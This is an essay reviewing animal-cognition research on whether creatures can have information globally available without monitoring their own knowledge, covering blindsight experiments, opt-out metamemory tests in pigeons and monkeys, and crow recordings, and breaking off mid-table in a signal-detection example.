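# Access to information without self-monitoring in animals, and what language requires

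## Having information available and monitoring oneself

An animal may be able to use information about the world without tracking how well it knows it. Psychologists and philosophers of mind therefore treat having information available and self-monitoring as separate capacities. Having information available means holding it in a form that can be used for many purposes at once, such as remembering, choosing and signalling. Self-monitoring means tracking one's own mental processing, such as registering that a memory has faded, that a guess is only a guess, or that the last answer was wrong. This distinction raises the questions of whether some animals have information available but do not monitor themselves, and whether language requires self-monitoring, as several theorists hold.

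Experiments with pigeons show how an animal might have information available without monitoring whether it has it. In delayed matching to sample, a pigeon pecks at a sample, typically a coloured light, waits through a delay, and then has to pick the same stimulus out of a set. *Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads* (Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita, 2019) describes a 1999 experiment in which Inman and Shettleworth let pigeons escape the test on some trials. A bird got six food pellets for a correct choice among three stimuli, a timeout and no food for a wrong choice, and a sure three pellets for escaping. Escaping therefore yields more food on average whenever the chance of being right is below one half. A bird that has forgotten the sample and pecks at random can expect two pellets, one fewer than it gets for escaping. So a bird that can tell whether it remembers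 should escape more often after long delays, when its accuracy drops. The pigeons did this when the escape option appeared together with the three stimuli, but not when it came before them.

The timing of the escape option matters because a bird that can see the stimuli may choose to escape simply because none of the three attracts a peck very strongly, which doesn't require inspecting its memory. Before the stimuli appear, the bird has little to go on except its memory and the length of the delay. Sutton and Shettleworth tried again in 2008, with 12 pellets for a correct answer and 5 for escaping. In a preliminary check, their pigeons preferred a gamble on 12 pellets when the odds were good and a sure 5 when the odds were poor. The same birds still failed to escape the long-delay tests in advance. A natural reading is that the pigeon cannot tell whether it remembers the colour.

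That reading is open to dispute. In a later experiment by Iwasaki and colleagues, two of four pigeons asked for hints more often before an unfamiliar sequence than before a familiar one, and the researchers suspect that the matching task leaves pigeons too little working memory for monitoring. Hampton (2019) considers the evidence of self-monitoring in pigeons relatively weak. It is therefore unsettled whether pigeons lack self-monitoring, but their failures show fairly clearly what lacking it would look like.

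### Access and self-monitoring

The most useful vocabulary for this subject comes from Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017). *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* begins with a driver who notices that the fuel light is on. The driver is aware of the light, but the car that produced the signal is not. To define this difference, they divide information processing into three categories, C0, C1 and C2.

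C0 is unconscious processing by specialised systems whose results do not become generally available. For example, when the car's fuel light comes on, every other system in the car carries on as before. The engine burns fuel at the same rate, and the car drives past petrol stations even if its own navigation map marks them. Much human processing is also like this. People recognise the written word "four" faster when the digit 4 has just flashed up, even if too briefly for them to notice.

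C1 is global availability, or access for short, which means that the whole creature can use the information. The driver can recall that the light is on, act on it and mention it to a passenger. Dehaene and colleagues attribute this to a global workspace, a system of limited capacity that selects one piece of information, holds it over time and shares it with many specialised processors. They think the workspace evolved because an animal has to settle on a single course of action. Their example is a thirsty elephant, which can head straight for the nearest water hole from as far as 50 kilometres away. To do that, it must combine what it senses with what it remembers, choose among the options, stick to its choice and coordinate the rest of its behaviour with it. A pigeon's peck at the matching colour is rather weak evidence of access, because it shows a memory driving one trained response,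 and C1 requires information to be available for many.

C2 is self-monitoring, in which a system obtains information about itself, such as whether it knows something or has just made an error. Psychologists call this metacognition. A car with C2 would keep a list of its own subprograms, estimate how likely each was to succeed, and revise the estimate when a part failed. A car with only C1 would pull into the petrol station, but it could not estimate how reliable its gauge or map was.

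Philosophers describe the same difference as one between first-order states, which are about the world, such as seeing a light, and higher-order states, which are about other mental states, such as being aware that one sees the light. In an experiment in the 2017 review, the same input affected the two differently. Bright moving dots shown to one eye kept people from seeing paler moving dots shown to the other. The unseen dots still helped people judge the direction of a later display that moved the same way, but did not affect their confidence in the judgement.

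Dehaene and colleagues call C1 and C2 "orthogonal", meaning that either can occur without the other in principle, though both depend on the prefrontal cortex in the human brain.

### Felt experience and the mirror

The definitions of C1 and C2 don't mention how anything feels. What it is like to be in a state is called phenomenal consciousness. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished it from what he called access consciousness, the availability of a mental representation for reasoning and the rational control of action, which is close to C1. Access in Block's sense does not require speech, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* points out, though speech is an important source of evidence for it in humans.

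Almost everyone agrees that the two concepts differ, but not on whether they pick out different things. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long describe this disagreement in their part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Block and others think that people have experiences they lack access to, while Daniel Dennett and some workspace theorists think that access is all there is to consciousness.

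Dehaene and colleagues lean towards a reduction of this kind. They cite blindsight, in which damage to the primary visual cortex leaves patients reporting that they are blind in part of the visual field. The patients can still locate objects there, but they cannot report seeing them and believe they are guessing, so C1 and C2 fail along with the experience. Olivia Carter, Block and five co-authors objected in a 2018 letter to *Science* that neither capacity is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that this begs the question. Blindsight cannot settle the dispute, because access, self-monitoring and experience are all lost together, and we cannot tell from this which depends on which. Shea and Heyes give another reason not to infer experience from self-monitoring, because they find it implausible that mere metarepresentation, a representation of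 a representation, requires consciousness. The questions about animals and language can be answered without settling how much, if anything, a pigeon with access but no self-monitoring feels.

Recognising oneself in a mirror is different from self-monitoring. Gordon Gallup showed that chimpanzees can do it, which means they can identify a body as their own. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), a paper about machines that also surveys the animal work, distinguishes this from Hampton's finding that rhesus monkeys decline memory tests when their memory is weak. Only the monkeys' behaviour bears on the state of a memory, and an animal could in principle pass either test and fail the other. The 2017 definition of C2 blurs this distinction a little by counting knowledge of the layout and position of one's body as self-knowledge. The dispute over animals and language concerns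 only the tracking of one's own mental processing, so "self-monitoring" is best kept for that.

### Grades of self-monitoring

Even in the narrow sense, self-monitoring comes in grades that differ a great deal in what they demand.

The least demanding form of self-monitoring is an automatic error signal. Just after a person gives a wrong response, and before any feedback arrives, electrodes on the scalp pick up a wave called the error-related negativity. Dehaene and colleagues consider two explanations. Evidence may keep accumulating after the decision and come to count against it. Or a low-level circuit that links sensation to movement and a higher-level circuit that represents the intention may process the same data in parallel, and a mismatch between them triggers the signal. They find the second explanation more compatible with how quickly the brain detects the error. Neither explanation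 requires the creature to have a concept of error.

Procedural metacognition is the control of behaviour by feelings such as uncertainty, without concepts of mental states. For example, the feeling that a name is on the tip of one's tongue can keep a person searching for it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such feelings arise from how mental processing is going, for instance how easily it runs, rather than from its content. They are reliable to the extent that they have correlated with success or failure in the past, and they can mislead, as when a hasty answer comes so smoothly that it seems right. Infants show procedural metacognition well before they can talk about their minds. At 18 months, after pointing to one of two boxes to get a hidden toy, they search longer in the chosen box if the choice was correct. At 20 months, they selectively turn to a caregiver for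 help when they cannot remember where the toy is.

Declarative metacognition is judging one's own mental states using concepts such as knowing and believing. It involves metarepresentation, since a thought like "I don't really know this" is a thought about a thought. It also supplies reasons that a person can report and revise. For example, someone who feels that a text is difficult can still decide that it is worth the effort.

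Theorists disagree about where in this series metacognition begins. Monists (the encyclopedia's term), such as Peter Carruthers, hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only if the creature explicitly judges itself to be uncertain. They explain the behaviour of infants and animals by simpler learning about the probability of reward. Dualists accept feelings as a second form of metacognition, and point to neural and behavioural evidence that the probability of being right influences behaviour separately from the probability of reward. Monists also argue that if unconscious prediction and correction were enough, keeping one's balance would count as metacognition, which seems absurd. Dualists answer that metacognition assesses the quality of information, for example in remembering or categorising, and that its feelings are conscious. On this view, an error signal that goes unnoticed is not metacognition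 either.

The answers to both questions depend on which grade of self-monitoring is meant. If it means using concepts to judge one's own states, animals that have access without it will be easy to find, but the claim that language requires it will need a good deal of argument. If an automatic error signal is enough, the claim about language is much easier to accept, but animals with no self-monitoring may be very hard to find.

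### People in whom the two come apart

Humans have both capacities, but one sometimes operates without the other. Typing is an example of self-monitoring without access. In 2010 Logan and Crump had skilled typists work at a computer that corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted others. According to Memory Key, a website on memory research, the typists reported what the screen showed, taking inserted errors for their own and missing the ones that had been corrected. Yet their typing slowed after real errors, corrected or not, and kept its pace after inserted ones. Logan and Crump proposed two processes, an inner loop that slows the keystrokes and an outer loop that supports conscious report. Dehaene and colleagues cite the study as an example of self-monitoring (C2) without access (C1), and add that an error-related negativity can also follow errors that people do not notice.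 Both findings concern the lowest grade of self-monitoring. They do not show that a feeling of doubt, let alone a judgement about one's own knowledge, can operate without access.

In their 2017 review, Dehaene and colleagues give false memories as an example of the opposite case, access without self-monitoring. A person can describe a memory and act on it, but sometimes lacks an accurate estimate of its reliability. Dehaene and colleagues trace this partly to the workspace, which takes a single sample from the ranges of probabilities that unconscious systems compute with. Information about uncertainty tends to get lost in the process, so people feel surer than they should.

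False memories are weaker support for access-only animals than they may appear. Someone with a vivid false memory usually does have a sense of how reliable it is, but that sense is mistaken. The person is still monitoring the memory, though inaccurately, and will doubt other memories appropriately. False memories therefore show that a particular piece of information can be available without accurate monitoring, which is not enough to show that a creature could have information available all its life and never monitor any of it.

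### The two theses

It is creatures of that kind that the first of two theses asserts to exist.

The *access-only thesis* is that some animals can hold information in mind, act on it flexibly and signal it to others, but do not monitor their own knowledge, doubts or errors.

*The language thesis:* a creature cannot have language unless it monitors itself.

Neither thesis entails the other, and they have mostly different defenders. Every animal with access might monitor itself to some degree, and language might still depend on that monitoring. Or some animals might have access without monitoring themselves, but lack language for a different reason, such as an inability to learn grammar.

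The 2017 authors do not go as far as claiming that animals have access without self-monitoring. They call C1 (having information available) an elementary property, present in infants and animals, and note that other primates share human visual illusions and human limits on how much can be held in mind at once. But they also credit some animals with C2 (self-monitoring), based on tests in which an animal can decline a trial or persist in a choice. Their examples of access without self-monitoring come from human life. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that a system can route information flexibly only if it maintains a model of its own capacity, which would seem to rule out animals that have access alone.

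Dehaene and colleagues hold that access does not require language, though they think language circuits may have helped the human brain share information internally much faster and more flexibly. They also describe how putting self-monitoring into words can help people, since two people who tell each other how confident they are make better joint decisions than either makes alone. This makes self-monitoring useful to speakers, but the language thesis requires it to be indispensable to them.

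Together, the two theses would imply that access-only animals cannot have language, however much they know and however freely they signal it. This follows only if both theses are about the same level of self-monitoring. If an animal lacks concepts of knowing and believing, but speakers need only an automatic signal to catch their slips, both theses could be true in different senses of "self-monitoring", and they would not show whether that animal could learn to talk.

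## How an animal without words can show that information is available to it

The access-only thesis depends on some animals having access to information, which is hard to establish without words. A monkey that reliably touches a light does not show by this that the light's position is available to it for other uses, such as memory or planning, because patients with blindsight also discriminate stimuli that they deny seeing.

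In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey recalls working with Helen, a rhesus monkey who had lost her primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex. Helen seemed completely blind at first. Within hours of Humphrey playing with her, she was reaching for pieces of apple, and seven years later she could run around a complex arena, avoiding obstacles and picking peanuts off the floor. Even such capable behaviour doesn't show whether Helen, if she could talk, would have said that she saw the peanuts.

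People's denials are also an imperfect standard. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), people who said they had not noticed an unexpected line on a screen still answered questions about it better than chance, as a group. Participants were also cautious about saying they had noticed anything. So "I saw nothing" can mean that the information was unavailable, or only that the person was not sure enough to mention it.

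An animal without words can give a non-verbal report, which is a trained or natural action that signals what the animal perceives or remembers. Experimenters look for cases in which an animal discriminates a stimulus without reporting it, and then ask what is different when the animal does report it. Access requires that information be available for many uses, but most experiments test only one or two of them.

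### Lights that monkeys locate but class as blanks

Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published the most influential experiment of this kind in 1995. They tested macaques that lacked V1 on one side of the brain, which impairs vision in the opposite half of the visual field. As Allen-Hermanson (2010) explains in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*, the monkeys started each trial by touching a square in the middle of a screen, and a light then flashed in one of the four corners. They earned a reward for touching the corner where the light had flashed, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time, even in the impaired half. In a second task, some trials had no flash, and on those the monkeys had to touch a large white square. In this task, when a light flashed in the impaired half, the monkeys touched the white square.

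Cowey and Stoerig (1997), in *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight*, found this in all three of their monkeys, using lights bright enough for them to locate almost perfectly. They also trained the monkeys to respond differently to one light and to two. When one of two lights fell in the impaired half, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as if only the other light were there.

Kelly and Mole (2006) point out in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys* that the obvious interpretation, that the monkeys have blindsight, assumes a monkey is likely to notice the same things in both tasks. The second task has a more complicated rule, which takes up more working memory and may narrow the monkey's attention. The white square was also always in the normal half of the screen, where it could attract attention. A monkey might therefore see the flash perfectly well in the first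 task and overlook it in the second.

Allen-Hermanson accepts that the experiments do not rule out inattention, but doubts that it is the problem. The monkeys could not recognise fruit or model snakes in the impaired half of their visual field even when they seemed to be attending to it, and a snake should be especially likely to attract a monkey's attention. Allen-Hermanson also proposes a better test, in which a monkey learns to touch a green square if it sees a shape and a red square if it does not. It then learns to touch one part of the green square if the shape is an X and another part if it is an O. A monkey with blindsight might touch the red square, but in the part that corresponds to the correct shape. A monkey that was only distracted would have no way of picking the correct part.

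Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, dealt with the problem more simply by using identical targets for both tasks in the same session. They removed V1 on the left side in two Japanese macaques. In the forced-choice task, a target always appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, a target appeared on only 30% of trials, and on the rest the monkey got juice for keeping its eyes still for 700 milliseconds. In the impaired half of the visual field, the monkeys were right on 93.8% and 92.4% of forced-choice trials. In the yes-no task, they looked at the target on only 50.6% and 58.3% of the trials that had one.

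These percentages are not directly comparable, because a guess is right half the time in forced choice. If a monkey detects the target on a proportion *q* of trials and guesses on the rest, its forced-choice accuracy is *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, so *q* = 2*p* − 1. An accuracy of 93.8% therefore implies that the monkey detected the target on 87.6% of trials, far more than the 50.6% on which it looked in the yes-no task. When Yoshida and Isa showed very dim targets on the normal side, this gap disappeared. One monkey looked on 70.0% of trials, close to the 66.6% predicted by the formula. So the difficulty of seeing a stimulus doesn't by itself explain the gap on the impaired side.

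A monkey might also detect the target but be reluctant to act on it. Signal detection theory separates this reluctance from poor detection. It assumes that each trial produces an internal signal of variable strength, and that the subject answers "yes" when the signal exceeds a criterion. Sensitivity is the difference between the average signal with a target and the average signal without one, relative to the signals' spread. Lowering the criterion produces more hits and more false alarms without changing sensitivity. Yoshida and Isa shifted the monkeys' criterion by varying how often targets appeared, and used the resulting hits and false alarms to estimate sensitivity. Sensitivity on the impaired side was clearly lower in the yes-no task than in forced choice, though still above zero.

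On the impaired side, the signal worked well for choosing where to look when a target was certain to be present, but much less well for deciding whether there was a target at all. On the normal side, the signal from a bright target worked well for both. The correct response to a target was the same eye movement in both tasks, so the difference can't be described as information reaching one response but not another. These results are some evidence that ordinary vision makes information available for more than one purpose, though the tasks tested only two.

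Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to mice in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*. They trained mice to run through a virtual scene towards striped targets. The mice had to run to the central target if it was the only one, but to the side target if one also appeared on the left or right. After losing V1 on the left, 14 of 16 mice mostly failed to run to the right-hand target when there was also one in the centre. Eight of those 14 did significantly better when the right-hand target appeared alone. As a group, the mice also ran right more often on those trials than when the screen showed no target, so the target was guiding them.

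An animal might also choose a competing target merely because the first one looks fainter. Bhatla and colleagues tested this by dimming the right-hand target for intact mice until they ran to the centre instead. These mice then did no better with the dim target alone than with no target. This result counts against the explanation, but Bhatla and colleagues concede that a loss of salience under other conditions might still produce the whole pattern. Their two kinds of trial also showed different scenes, a weakness that Yoshida and Isa had removed from the monkey experiments.

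### What "nothing there" is about

According to *Roots of blindsight*, Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys classify lights in the blind field as "unseen" by touching a white square. If this were literally true, the touch would be a higher-order report, about the monkey's own seeing, and the monkey would have at least some self-monitoring. But the touch could instead be a first-order report that there is no light on the screen.

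The second reading is enough to explain the behaviour. Suppose the monkey has learned to touch a light if there is one and the white square otherwise. After the operation, a light in the impaired half doesn't register strongly enough to count as a light, so the monkey touches the square, as it would on a blank trial. It can be wrong about the screen without having any view about its own eyesight, just as someone who glances into a dark cupboard can wrongly say that it is empty without having thought about how well they can see.

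The training gives the monkey no reason to learn anything more. Yoshida and Isa trained their monkeys before the operation, with targets that were easy to see, so the trials on which a monkey saw no target were almost always the trials without one. The reward depended on whether there was a target, and the monkeys were never rewarded for correctly reporting that they didn't see a target that was there.

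Yoshida and Isa call the monkeys' choice an economic decision to obtain juice, in contrast to a human patient's introspective report. They compare the monkeys with G.Y., a patient with blindsight. When asked whether a stimulus was present, G.Y. was biased towards "no", whereas the monkeys were biased towards "yes" on their impaired side. G.Y.'s bias disappeared when the experimenters told him to guess whenever he was unsure, so he could apparently treat "did you see it?" and "was it there?" as different questions. The monkeys' answers are more like answers to the second question, although Yoshida and Isa caution that the monkeys' bias might come from the design, in which they chose between moving their eyes and keeping them still.

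The mouse experiment gives even less reason to adopt the higher-order reading. A mouse that runs to the central target is running to something it sees. Bhatla and colleagues considered whether the mouse might be expressing uncertainty about the right-hand side, but rejected this because going to the centre on those trials earned no reward and did not let it skip anything.

A monkey's judgment that there is "nothing there" can be purely first-order, because the monkey can set its criterion through trial and error, looking more readily when looking has recently been rewarded. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys adjusted their criterion this way when targets became more or less common. The criterion reflects how reliable the signal has been, but the monkey does not need to represent that reliability. If it had to reach the judgment by reasoning, it would seem to need some knowledge of its own eyesight,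 since failing to see a light is evidence that there is no light only if one would have seen it.

A third response would give better evidence for the higher-order reading. A monkey could learn to press one key for a light, another for no light, and a third when something blocks its view. If it then pressed the third key for lights in its impaired half, without further training, it would be distinguishing "there is nothing there" from "I can't see there", as human patients do. Yoshida and Isa likewise say that showing that their monkeys lacked confidence would require a separate confidence judgement. Without such evidence, a non-verbal report can still show that information is available, and this doesn't require assuming that the animal monitors itself, unless any conscious percept already involves an internal check on the signal, as some theorists hold.

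### Cues that push behaviour in opposite directions

Blindsight experiments require brain damage. An alternative is to show an intact animal the same stimulus for a longer or shorter time, in a task where changing the duration reverses the stimulus's effect. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) describe such a task in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*. They told 36 people to find a reward in one of two treasure chests on a screen. Before each choice a star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. A person who notices the star and works out the rule can win every time. If the star draws someone's attention without being noticed, that person should do worse than chance.

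People quickly learned to choose the opposite chest when the star was easy to see. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds and a masking image followed, they said they had not seen it and did significantly worse than chance. Rhesus monkeys showed the same reversal. They learned to choose correctly when the star was visible, but when it was very brief they were right only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. If the brief star had not registered at all, the monkeys would have been right half the time.

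Crump and Birch report in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* that the researchers also used eye movements to compare four macaques with 145 people. Each subject had to look at a target that appeared opposite a cue. Compared with an uninformative cue, a 250-millisecond cue made both species faster to find the target, and a very brief cue made them slower.

A longer cue is also a stronger signal, so it might be easier to learn from whether or not the animal is aware of it. Ben-Haim and colleagues addressed this by telling some human participants about the brief cues partway through. Many then began to see the cues and did almost as well as with long ones, although the signal was no stronger. Monkeys can't be told about the cues. As Crump and Birch say, the argument for monkeys therefore rests on their similarity to humans, and it would be much weaker for bees or octopuses.

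In a 2021 commentary on the study, Robert Hampton adds that it does not meet the usual standard for a double dissociation, which requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two kinds of behaviour. The study varied only the duration of the cue, in a single task. Hampton also asks why people can learn grammar and complex motor skills unconsciously, yet need consciousness simply to look away from a star. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, thinks the strategy is circular because it uses human reports to interpret monkeys' behaviour, and so assumes an answer to the original question of whether an animal that responds like a human also feels like one.

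These are good objections to the claim that the experiment detects felt experience, but they are weaker against a claim about access. Gutfreund accepts that a sufficiently noticeable stimulus can enter working memory and engage higher processes that hold back a reflex, which is close to what access means. The monkeys used a cue to locate a different place, despite their natural tendency to look at the cue. That is more than a reflex, but it is a single trained use of the cue. The study does not show that a monkey could remember the star a minute later or match it to a picture.

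### Neurons that follow the report

Brain recordings can show how far a signal travels when an animal reports a stimulus and when it does not. For *The threshold for conscious report* (2018), van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues trained monkeys to detect a faint circle that appeared for 50 milliseconds on half of the trials. After another 450 milliseconds, the monkey looked at where the circle had been to report it, or at a grey dot to report its absence. The researchers recorded from V1, V4 (a later visual area) and part of the prefrontal cortex, and compared trials on which the monkey detected a circle with trials on which it missed an equally faint one.

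The signal from a missed circle faded at different stages, depending on how hard the circle was to detect. When the monkey missed the hardest circles, activity in V1 was 46% of what it was when the monkey detected them, and activity in V4 was only 14%. For easier circles, the figure was still 83% in V4 but only 22% in the prefrontal cortex. Activity in the visual areas could be at least as strong for an easy circle that the monkey missed as for a hard one that it reported. Only the prefrontal activity was consistently stronger when the monkey reported the circle.

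Van Vugt and colleagues explain this by "ignition", the idea that a signal becomes reportable when it is strong enough to set off self-sustaining activity in higher brain areas, which then broadcast it. In their mathematical model, the frontal and parietal areas excite each other, so activity above a threshold keeps itself going while weaker activity dies away. The activity also varies at random, so it sometimes crosses the threshold without a stimulus, causing a false alarm. In the monkeys, too, prefrontal activity was higher before false alarms than on trials when they correctly reported that there was no circle.

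The experiment supports ignition as an account of how a signal becomes reportable, but it doesn't establish that the information was available for many uses. The monkeys made only one kind of report. These prefrontal neurons help to plan eye movements, so their strong activity might have been preparation for looking at the circle's position. Van Vugt and colleagues acknowledge that reporting alone may explain their results. Sorting trials by report creates another problem. Liu (2025) explains in *Did you see it?* that cautious reporting can make brain activity seem a better guide to what people are conscious of than it is.

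Experimenters can avoid training an animal to report by using something it already does. In *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli*, they showed a different image to each eye, which makes perception switch between the two, and put a small spot to look at in each image. In people, the spot they followed matched the image they reported by pressing buttons with an average accuracy of 93%. The experimenters then used the method with two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. This removes one artefact of training, though following a spot is again only one use of the information.

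In a 2020 experiment described in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert trained two carrion crows to report whether a barely visible stimulus had appeared. A coloured cue indicated how to answer only after a delay. With one colour, the crow had to respond if there had been a stimulus, and with the other, it had to respond if there had been none. This separated the report from the movement, because during the delay the crow could know whether it had seen something but not what it would have to do.

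The researchers recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the bird forebrain with a role similar to that of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Some neurons there followed the strength of the stimulus. According to *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, their activity peaked about 225 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, whereas from about 380 to 1,000 milliseconds many neurons distinguished between the crow's two answers. According to *The conscious crow* (Güntürkün, 2021), some neurons signalled the upcoming choice rather than the physical stimulus or the intended action. When a crow missed a faint stimulus, or reported one that wasn't there, the activity of these neurons matched the crow's answer.

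Gutfreund objects that the crows were making a perceptual decision, not reporting an experience. Every such decision involves choosing one way or the other on the same sensory evidence, so some neurons are bound to follow the choice. This objection seems right, and it also applies to van Vugt and colleagues' monkeys. But the delayed rule makes the crow study better evidence of access. The crows could use whatever they retained from the stimulus to produce either of two opposite responses, depending on a rule that arrived later. This flexibility is modest, but it is more than the monkeys needed.

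A workspace also has to select some information at the expense of the rest. For a 2025 study, *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows*, experimenters looked for signs of this selection in the same brain region. They showed two crows a cue at the top, middle or bottom of a screen before showing the colours that mattered, and recorded from 356 neurons. Of these, 29% responded to the cue's location alone, 4% to colour alone and 23% to both. The region therefore carries information about where a crow should attend, as expected if it helps select what becomes available. The recordings do not show that the selected colour is then available for anything beyond the task. According to *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025), the evidence from birds is so far consistent with two rival theories of consciousness as well as the workspace theory.

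### Learning across a gap

Trace conditioning is much easier to try in many species. A tone sounds and stops, and after a gap of perhaps a second, a puff of air hits the eye. The subject learns to blink before the puff. In delay conditioning, the more familiar procedure, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. Trace conditioning requires something in the brain to bridge the gap, so it looks like a test of whether information stays available after a stimulus has gone.

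Robert Clark and Larry Squire found that people learned to blink across the gap between the tone and the puff only if they could report that the tone predicted the puff. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* recounts that amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed to form memories that one can consciously recall, learned delay conditioning at a normal rate but failed at trace conditioning. In Bhatla and colleagues' mice, temporarily silencing the hippocampus on one side produced the same blindsight-like behaviour as removing V1, and the researchers speculate that conscious vision may need the hippocampus as a very brief memory store.

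Honeybees and fruit flies can also learn when a gap separates a signal from the event it predicts. Some researchers have inferred that these insects are conscious, as *Fishnition* reports, but the link between trace conditioning and awareness is weak even in humans. People have learned this way when a mask hid the signal, and so have some patients in a vegetative state. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* (2024) adds reports of trace conditioning under anaesthesia and during sleep. In Clark and Squire's experiment, learning depended on knowing that the tone predicted the puff, not just on hearing the tone. A bee's success might therefore reflect knowledge of a relation between events, or a simpler mechanism that keeps a trace of the signal going for a second or two.

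Even if trace conditioning did require awareness in humans, it would be weak evidence of access in a bee. The animal remembers the signal across the gap, but the signal produces only one response, such as a blink or, in a bee, extending the tongue. This is weaker evidence than the crows' reports because the procedure doesn't test whether the bee can use the remembered signal in a second way.

The remedy is to test many uses together. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020), Jonathan Birch proposes that conscious perception makes a cluster of abilities easier. Crump and Birch suggest how to look for such a cluster. Suppose an animal's performance in the cueing task jumps once a stimulus lasts about 50 milliseconds. Experimenters could then check whether its performance in trace conditioning, learning that connects two senses, and learning to reverse a rule also jumps at about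 that duration. A stronger signal could explain a jump in one task, but this explanation becomes less likely with each additional task that has the same threshold.

One possible reply is that conscious perception helps humans only with accurate verbal report, in which case no test of this kind would work on an animal without language. Birch considers this view, but the crossover in people's performance with Ben-Haim and colleagues' treasure chests makes it hard to believe, because being able to report the star went with being able to use it. The reply is weak for access in any case, since access is defined by the range of uses information can serve, and finding a common threshold across many of those uses comes close to measuring access directly.

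Crump and Birch also list metacognition among the abilities to test, but the access-only thesis requires treating it separately from the others. As a stimulus is made longer, an access-only animal should start to do better in cueing, trace conditioning and reversal learning at the same threshold, but should get no better at judging whether it is likely to be right.

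## Animals that decline hard tests, and whether they monitor themselves

An animal that has access to information but does not monitor itself should be unable to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers use the opt-out test to see whether an animal can tell, by letting it decline a trial and take a small, guaranteed reward instead of risking an error. Pigeons in the matching task did not decline more often when they were likely to be wrong if they had to decide before seeing the choices. Macaques succeed at the test, but researchers disagree about whether this requires self-monitoring.

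### Hampton's memory test

Much of the later work follows an experiment that Robert Hampton published in 2001, which Shea and Heyes (2009) describe in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*. Each trial began by showing a monkey one of four pictures on a screen, from a set that changed every day. The screen then went blank for between 12.5 and 200 seconds, after which two flags usually appeared. If the monkey touched the test flag, all four pictures came up, and it earned a peanut by picking the one it had seen. If it touched the escape flag, it skipped the test and got a pellet of ordinary monkey food, which it liked less. On about a third of trials only the test flag appeared, so the monkey had to take the test.

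The monkey escaped more often after longer delays. This alone shows little, because the monkey might have learned that tests go badly after a long wait. Hampton therefore compared accuracy on chosen and forced tests at the same delay. Suppose that after 100 seconds a monkey still remembers the picture half the time, and otherwise guesses among the four. It will get 62.5% of forced tests right. If it decides only by the delay, the tests it chooses to take are no easier than the rest, so it will get 62.5% of those right too. If it escapes whenever it has forgotten, it will get all its chosen tests right. In the experiment, accuracy on forced tests fell as the delay grew, while accuracy on chosen tests stayed high. The monkey was evidently avoiding particular tests it would have failed, though Shea and Heyes would like to see the result in more than one monkey.

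In another experiment, Hampton sometimes left out the picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember. The monkeys declined most of these tests. Foote (2010) reports in *Play It Again* that the monkeys declined these tests more often than normal ones from the first session, which gave them little chance to learn by trial and error that they did badly on tests without a picture.

Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, explains why these controls matter. A student who spends longer on the thickest chapters of a textbook is managing their learning well, but with cues Hampton calls public, because anyone can see which chapters are thick. A psychologist trying to recall the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has private cues, because nobody else can judge as well whether the title will come back. Hampton argues that we should credit an animal with using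 private cues only after ruling out public ones.

The earliest opt-out experiment on an animal, by David Smith and colleagues in 1995, shows how hard it is to tell whether an animal that declines a test is monitoring itself. A dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin used it mostly for tones close to 2,100 hertz. It might have felt unsure about those tones. But it might instead have learned that it was rewarded less often for tones in that range, or that its own hesitation tended to come before an error. It might also have pressed the third paddle because its tendency to press either of the others was too weak.

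Hampton's 2001 experiment is much less open to these explanations. The pictures changed daily, and the monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before it appeared, so they had no choices to hesitate over and no competing urge to answer. They might have noticed that they were inattentive, perhaps from their posture. But to explain the trials without a picture this way, we would have to suppose that monkeys became attentive only when they saw a picture. Hampton tentatively concludes that the monkeys were assessing their own memory. They might have needed only an internal flag indicating that some memory was present, or they might have tried to recall the picture and judged by how vividly it came to mind.

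### How weak evidence can produce the same results

Hampton reached this conclusion by ruling out alternatives, and says the list of them is probably incomplete. An animal might instead decline because its evidence is weak, without assessing either the evidence or itself.

Suppose an animal has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. On each trial, its senses supply a single number as evidence. The number is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 when the dots drift right or −1 when they drift left. The animal answers "right" if the number is positive and "left" if it is negative. The number has the correct sign 84% of the time, so the animal's accuracy on forced tests is 84%.

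Now suppose that the animal can decline, and does so whenever the number is within 0.5 of zero. When the dots drift right, the number is above 0.5 on 69% of trials and below −0.5 on 7%. The animal declines the remaining 24%. It answers on 76% of trials, and 91% of those answers (69 out of 76) are right.

Making the dots harder to judge brings the two means closer to zero. With the same cutoffs, the results are as follows.

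| Distance of each mean from zero | Accuracy on forced tests | Trials the animal declines | Accuracy on chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 98% | 6% | 99% |
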